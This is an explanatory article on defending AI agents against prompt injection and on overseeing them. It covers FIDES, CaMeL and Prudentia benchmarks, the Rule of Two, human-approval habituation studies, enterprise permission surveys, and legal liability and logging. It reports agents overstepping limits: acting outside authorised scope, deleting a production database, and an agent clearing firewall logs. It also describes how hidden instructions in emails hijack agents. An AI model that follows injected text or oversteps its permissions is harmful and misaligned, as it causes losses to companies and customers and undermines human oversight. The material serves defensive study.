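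Under the first rule, a model that reads one email from a stranger can no longer issue a refund, because all its later decisions rest partly on untrusted data. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool or have a second model answer a question about it. The company can restrict that answer to yes or no, so that the stranger can influence the plan by at most one bit. The answer can still be wrong if the complaint in the email is false.

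Unlike CaMeL, FIDES has a main model that plans as it goes. The model can also open a variable and read the text, but it can then no longer take some actions.

Both systems focus on tool calls, but EchoLeak sent data out through the answer that Copilot displayed, and FIDES checks answers to the user only if a company configures it to. The labels also don't detect ordinary mistakes. If the agent misreads a trusted record and proposes a refund of $800 instead of $80, the data-flow rules allow the refund.

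### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks into which researchers can plant hidden instructions. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. These totals exclude cases that the researchers inspected and judged harmless. Under the benchmark's own scoring, 160 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and three against FIDES. Hiding untrusted text accounted for most of the reduction, since only 21 attacks succeeded when the researchers turned off the policy rules.

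The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same rules. A company that has no such rules would care more about the comparison with the unprotected agent in the first column. Averaged across the four groups, that agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Many of the lost banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables caused some of the other losses. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger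 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent used it. The remaining attacks crossed from one agent to another because the receiving agent treated the first agent's message as a trusted instruction. A new version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data separately, and no attack succeeded against it.

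On a separate benchmark, CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. The researchers switched off CaMeL's policies for these tests, so the figures measure only the effect of separating planning from untrusted text.

Policies can lower task success much more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halves CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In *SPA* (2026), data-flow rules lowered task success from 53.0% to 29.0%. Without those rules, only four of 949 attempted attacks had succeeded. The rules stopped all four, so most of the protection came from making the plan first.

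Some newer designs reduce task completion less. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose rules are always on. It matched the banking results of CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. They also gave a computer-checked proof that their software tracks labels correctly, but this guarantee still depends on the company labelling its data correctly. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent recover from a blocked step instead of abandoning the task. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Its tasks were different, so the results are not directly comparable.

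Stronger models also gain less from this protection. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested models without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. They caution that attacks stronger than those in the benchmark might still succeed against GPT-5.5. Giving up 13 points of task success to stop so few attacks is probably a bad trade unless the agent makes payments or takes other consequential actions.

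In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair comparison would also count the approvals an unprotected agent needs, since companies rarely let one take consequential actions alone. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the data-flow rules into account when planning and sends only calls that break them to a person. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES.

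Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. But the user has to read the email carefully before endorsing it, because the agent will then treat any instruction hidden in it as trusted.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule that a company can apply before it builds anything. Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

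- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person must supervise it or another reliable check must be in place. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's trifecta but widened the last element from communicating externally to changing anything, so the rule also covers mistaken refunds.

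The refund agent has all three properties. It needs A to read complaints, which come from untrusted senders, and B to look up the charge. The practical choice is to restrict C by having the agent draft the refund and the email for the clerk to approve. The company could also split the work between two sessions, one that reads the complaint and another that receives only an order number and issues the refund.

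The rule is easy to remember and requires no new software, but Meta acknowledges that it doesn't address agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only trusted data. It complies with the rule but could still delete a database by mistake, as happened at PocketOS. When an agent needs all three properties, the rule often relies on a person's approval, and Meta warns that people may approve blindly.

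### How carefully do people approve?

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

Even a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If one call in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of calls. An experiment Anthropic ran through a research vendor is better evidence of how well people catch harmful calls. The vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

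Anthropic makes auto mode and benefits from this result. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so engineers working on their own company's systems may be more careful. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without habituation, the tendency of people to pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it.

Other studies have similar findings. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people reviewing agent-written code had an approval rate 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. Some of the increase could reflect justified trust in the agents, but practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time.

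Many people eventually turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems.

### One harmful call in 200

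Suppose an agent asks an employee to approve 200 calls a day, and one of them is harmful. Assume that the harmful call is equally likely to come at any point, and that the employee does as well as Anthropic's testers, refusing 17% of harmful calls among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Her chance of stopping it is

(50/200 × 17%) + (150/200 × 5%) = 8%.

The harmful call would therefore get through on 92 days out of 100. Handling 200 requests would also take her 54 minutes a day, based on the median of 16.3 seconds that people spent on a plain approval prompt in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026).

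If auto mode checked the calls instead, it would miss the harmful one on about 11 days out of 100. At the 0.4% error rate Anthropic reported earlier, it would also wrongly block about one harmless call a day.

Adding human approval to auto mode would have made little difference in Anthropic's experiment. Auto mode stopped 937 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers refused only six of the ones it missed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943. For human approval to add more, the employee needs a better request to judge.

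### What a request should show

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that approving it would violate the user's instruction.

They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on harmless requests and half on harmful ones. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

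| The prompt shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The call, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, stating the combined effect reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement also gave no advantage when the harm depended on a chain of several files, where both groups approved seven of 30 harmful requests.

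Even so, a prompt is more useful if it states the action's effect outside the agent, because a reviewer usually knows what she wants to happen to a customer or a file but may not know what a command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that a short command to run a script can look routine even though the script can do almost anything. For the refund agent, a useful request would be: "Pay Ms Reed $400. The disputed charge is $80. The company may not get the money back." *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user can recover from an action.

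The agent should not write this statement, because a misled agent might describe the payment as routine. Hossain and colleagues' system builds the statement from a separate record of what the agent has done. It also ties the approval to the exact call, so the agent cannot get approval for $80 and then send $400.

The record can also be incomplete or wrong. In a separate test, their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A missed violation would not appear in the prompt, and a reviewer who had come to trust the summary might approve the call more readily.

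### Every call or only the final ones?

A company could ask for approval only when an action can't be undone, such as emailing a customer's record to a stranger. Suppose six of the 200 calls are irreversible and the harmful one is among them. With the fullest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, the employee would spend about three minutes a day on approvals instead of 54.

She would probably also judge them better. If she did as well as the people who saw that prompt, she would stop the harmful call 76% of the time. But half of their requests were harmful, so they had good reason to be suspicious. If she did only as well as Anthropic's testers early in a session, she would stop it 17% of the time, which is still better than 8%.

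The other 194 calls would go ahead without her approval, so the company still needs automatic limits on their number and total value, and an alarm for unusual activity. She may also get more than six requests a day, since Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility gate often paused even harmless runs.

Software should trigger the request for approval, since agents that consult users often do so only after overstepping. In a similar arrangement, an engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for his own coding but checks each of Claude's reviews of other people's code himself before it goes out. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

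When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to answer a request for approval. A refund can usually wait until morning, but an agent repairing a failed server at night may have to choose between leaving customers without service and making a change that nobody can undo. For such work, the company can decide in advance which irreversible actions the agent may take alone, and have an on-call engineer approve the rest.

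## How far have companies, standards and the law caught up?

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production system without anyone checking its work.

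The 70% figure doesn't show how much authority companies have handed over, because it could include both a company that lets an agent reset passwords and one that lets it pay suppliers. It also doesn't show that they were wrong to hand it over, because people who face a constant stream of approval requests stop few of the harmful ones. It is more worrying that 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

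Zorz recommends a written list of the systems, data and actions each agent may touch. Only a quarter of respondents said that defining an agent's permissions was one of their two main controls. Zorz quotes an executive at Illumio, which sells software that limits which systems can connect to one another and would benefit if companies followed this advice.

### Broad claims and narrower questions

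*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey by Syskit, which sells software for managing access in Microsoft 365. The 327 respondents are responsible for Microsoft 365 at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees. Only 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools such as Copilot, and the rest had done a partial review or none. A review matters because Copilot can search whatever an employee is allowed to open, and 41% of the organisations had internal sites open to all staff.

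The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 decision-makers for Cequence, which sells security for agents. The respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

All three surveys asked a broad question about confidence and a narrower one about practice:

| Survey | Broad claim | Narrower question |
|---|---|---|
| Zorz | 84% have visibility into how AI accesses data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
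| Syskit | 91% are confident they can see which agents are active and what they can reach | 22% have a formal policy on what agents may access |
| Syskit | 83% know exactly who can access sensitive data | 4% could give an auditor a complete access report within an hour |
| EMA | 94% are confident their agents have no more access than they need | 33% give agents only the access they need |

A vendor can widen such a gap by choosing a demanding follow-up question. Few companies need an access report within an hour, and a company can watch its agents closely without a formal policy. The EMA result is harder to attribute to the choice of question, because both questions concern the same thing. At least 61% of respondents (94 − 33) must have been confident that their agents had no excess access while not limiting that access to what the agents needed.

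In the same EMA survey, 65% of organisations reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorized access, according to TechInformed. For 29% this had a measurable impact, and 36% caught it in time. Because the 65% is a share of organisations rather than tasks, it is compatible with agents that rarely exceed their authority. If an agent does so in one task in 10,000, a company has a 63% chance of at least one case after 10,000 tasks (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

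### Borrowed and forgotten access

Only 9% of Syskit's respondents said they let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it, but data from real systems suggest that agents use employees' access more often than that. Nudge Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling the AI software that employees use, analysed its own customers' systems. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents there often ran on the credentials of the employee who created them. Others had their own accounts or used a connection shared by a whole team.

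Nudge gives no percentage, so the two results are not directly comparable. They may both be right, because Syskit asked managers what their organisation allows, while employees can build agents in a project tracker or sales system without telling anyone. Syskit also asked about full permissions, and an employee who connects an agent to her calendar gives it only some of her permissions. Among Nudge's customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, and about 44% had more than ten.

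Agents also keep their access after people stop using them. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Arrakis Security's 12-week analysis of thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still held working credentials and connections. Some of these were not abandoned, since an agent that prepares a quarterly report is idle for most of the year. But 44% had not run in 180 days, a period in which a quarterly agent would have run.

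About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start on a request from outside the company that they had no way to verify. That is roughly 19% of all enabled agents (0.76 × 0.25). Arrakis also found that 19% of agents used keys that never expire. Arrakis sells security for agents, and its customers may not be typical, but it measured these figures directly instead of asking managers to estimate them.

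Arrakis's chief executive blames the lack of an owner, and a Cloud Security Alliance survey supports this. Only 15% of organisations said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Zenity, another seller of agent security, commissioned the alliance's 2026 report on the subject, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*. Naming an owner costs less than most of the remedies these companies sell, and an owner could switch off an agent that nobody uses.

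### What the guidance asks for

The most cautious guidance comes from national cybersecurity agencies. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to give an agent broad access, and to consider whether a simpler process would do the job. The agencies also recommend that each agent have its own identity with its own cryptographic keys, and that systems refuse any agent not on a register.

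OpenAI, which sells agents, is more permissive. In its August guide, it expects a company to let an agent process routine invoices, as long as the payments system enforces a limit and someone else decides on new commitments. It asks for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. A company should also be able to stop an agent and, separately, revoke its access, because an access token can remain valid after the task ends.

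A company that strictly followed the agencies' advice would not deploy the refund agent, because it reads customer records and pays out money. Under OpenAI's guide, the company could deploy it with a cap in the payments system and a check before each payment.

They also differ on approval. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest having several agents agree, and for high-stakes actions, they suggest having a person approve as well. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, which makes their agreement a weaker protection. NIST's August post *Back to the Future* warns that approvals given out of habit undermine the accountability they were meant to provide.

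NIST has so far asked more questions than it has answered. In February, a draft concept paper by Booth and colleagues sought comments on a possible demonstration project. One of its questions was how to achieve non-repudiation, which means tying an agent's action to a human authorization so firmly that nobody can later deny it. The project would initially leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, but the project was still only planned in November, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

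Other NIST work has moved faster. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. In October, it published a second post on agent identity, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). A draft classification of attacks on agents is open for comment until 18 December.

In December 2025, the nonprofit OWASP first published its list of the ten main risks in agentic applications, which includes goal hijacking, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privilege, and failures that spread from one agent to another. OWASP also recommends "least agency", or giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. This goes further than least privilege, because an agent with narrow permissions may still have too much freedom to act alone. OpenAI and the national agencies point companies to OWASP's work. The list is more useful as a checklist for finding weaknesses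 than as a standard to comply with.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. The document defines a control incident as a significant action by an agent that breaks its operator's limits and that nobody instructed. If the refund agent pays three customers when the clerk asked only for suggestions, that could be a control incident. Prompt injection doesn't count, because the attacker gave an instruction, so a payment to a stranger caused by hidden text is an ordinary security incident. A company that counts only one of these two kinds of incident will underestimate how often its agent does something its user did not authorise.

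### Rules that bind

All of this guidance is voluntary for private companies, but it can still matter legally. A customer can require it in a contract, and a court deciding whether a company was negligent may consider what official bodies recommended.

Most of the binding rules predate AI agents and apply whatever software a company uses. If the refund agent emails Ms Reed's record to a stranger, this is a personal data breach under EU data protection law. The company must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Meta reported the misuse of its account recovery system under similar US state laws.

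The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that uses such a system must keep the logs it automatically generates for at least six months, if the company controls them. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027. Most refund agents would not count as high-risk.

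Financial companies face stricter expectations. Raghu Nandakumara, the Illumio executive whom Zorz quotes, says regulators in the UK and Australia expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does.

### The company that deploys the agent

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for an AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

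The case is a limited guide to agents because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and because the chatbot gave wrong information but took no action. But the reasoning extends easily to agents, since a company that is responsible for what its software tells a customer is presumably also responsible for a payment the software makes.

US statutes dealt with automated action well before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The company in OpenAI's example, whose invoice agent renews a subscription without permission, could therefore be bound by the renewal. The federal E-SIGN Act also requires the agent's action to be legally attributable to the party it would bind. A company could use this requirement to contest a contract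 that an intruder made with a stolen token, but it would need evidence of the theft.

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. The law covers both developers and users, so it doesn't determine which of them should pay.

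### The employee, the developer and the tool provider

An employee rarely has to compensate an outsider for an agent's mistake, even if the agent used her credentials, because employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. But her employer may discipline or dismiss her for an action logged under her name.

Amazon sued Perplexity in 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop using a customer's Amazon login. In March 2026, a federal judge in California found at a preliminary stage that Comet probably had the customer's permission but not Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop the agent's access. Perplexity appealed. If other courts take the same view, an employee who lets an agent sign in to a supplier's website may need the supplier's permission too.

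A vendor can be a defendant when its software makes decisions for its customers, so Nandakumara went too far in telling Zorz that "the vendor is never the answer" when a company asks who is accountable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him on behalf of the employers that used it. In 2024, a federal judge allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense, because they had delegated part of their hiring to its software. In 2025, the judge let the age discrimination claims proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling found Workday liable.

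The contract between a company and its supplier usually determines who pays for an agent's mistake. OpenAI's 2023 business terms, for example, limited its liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Under such a term, a company that spends $50,000 a year on a model and loses $2 million through an agent's mistake could recover at most $50,000 from the supplier, even if it proved that the model caused the mistake. Companies therefore have a strong reason to limit what an agent can do, because they will bear most of any large loss themselves.

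The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. But only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. A European company in PocketOS's position could not use it to recover the cost of a deleted production database.

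OpenAI makes the platform that runs a company's agents responsible for protecting any credentials it stores, while the company decides which data the agents can reach and when someone must approve an action. A failure at the platform can affect many customers at once. Markovic recounts how, in 2025, attackers stole tokens that companies had granted to an AI chat tool called Drift and used them to take data from hundreds of those companies. A company whose data is stolen this way may have a claim against the tool's provider, but it may also have to notify its own customers and answer their complaints.

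### What a log can prove

Each of these claims depends on evidence about what happened. Suppose the payments log records a $450 refund to a customer who invented a complaint, made under the clerk's login at 2:02 pm. At least five explanations fit:

| What happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The clerk issued the refund by hand | The program that sent the request, and no agent task at that time |
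| She told the agent to issue it | Her request to the agent |
| The agent went further than she asked | Her request, compared with the tool call |
| A hidden instruction misled the agent | The text the agent read before the call |
| A thief used her token | The program and machine that presented it |

If the log records only the login, the entry looks the same in all five cases, so it provides no evidence for one explanation over another. Yet the consequences differ greatly. In one case the clerk might lose her job, while in another the company might have a claim against a supplier or report a fraud to the police.

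People may treat such a log as proof anyway. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change a branch's accounts without the branch knowing. Horizon was not AI, but people could easily make the same mistake with the logs of an agent that acts under an employee's name.

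OpenAI recommends recording, at a minimum, who started the task, which agent carried it out, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals or refusals, and the result. With those records, investigators could distinguish between most of the possible explanations for the $450 refund. To identify a stolen token, they would also need sign-in data from the company's ordinary security systems. Giving an agent its own identity creates part of this record automatically, which is one reason OpenAI, NIST and the national agencies all recommend doing so.

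The agent must not be able to alter the record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has broad access to files. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs.

Keeping more evidence has drawbacks. Agents produce long, repetitive logs that are hard to search, and storing the text an agent reads can create a second copy of customers' private messages. OpenAI suggests keeping references and decisions but as little of the content as possible. That could remove the one email that would show a hidden instruction had misled the agent. A sensible compromise is to log a reference to each email and keep the original in the mailbox, under its normal access rules, for at least as long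 as customers can dispute a payment.
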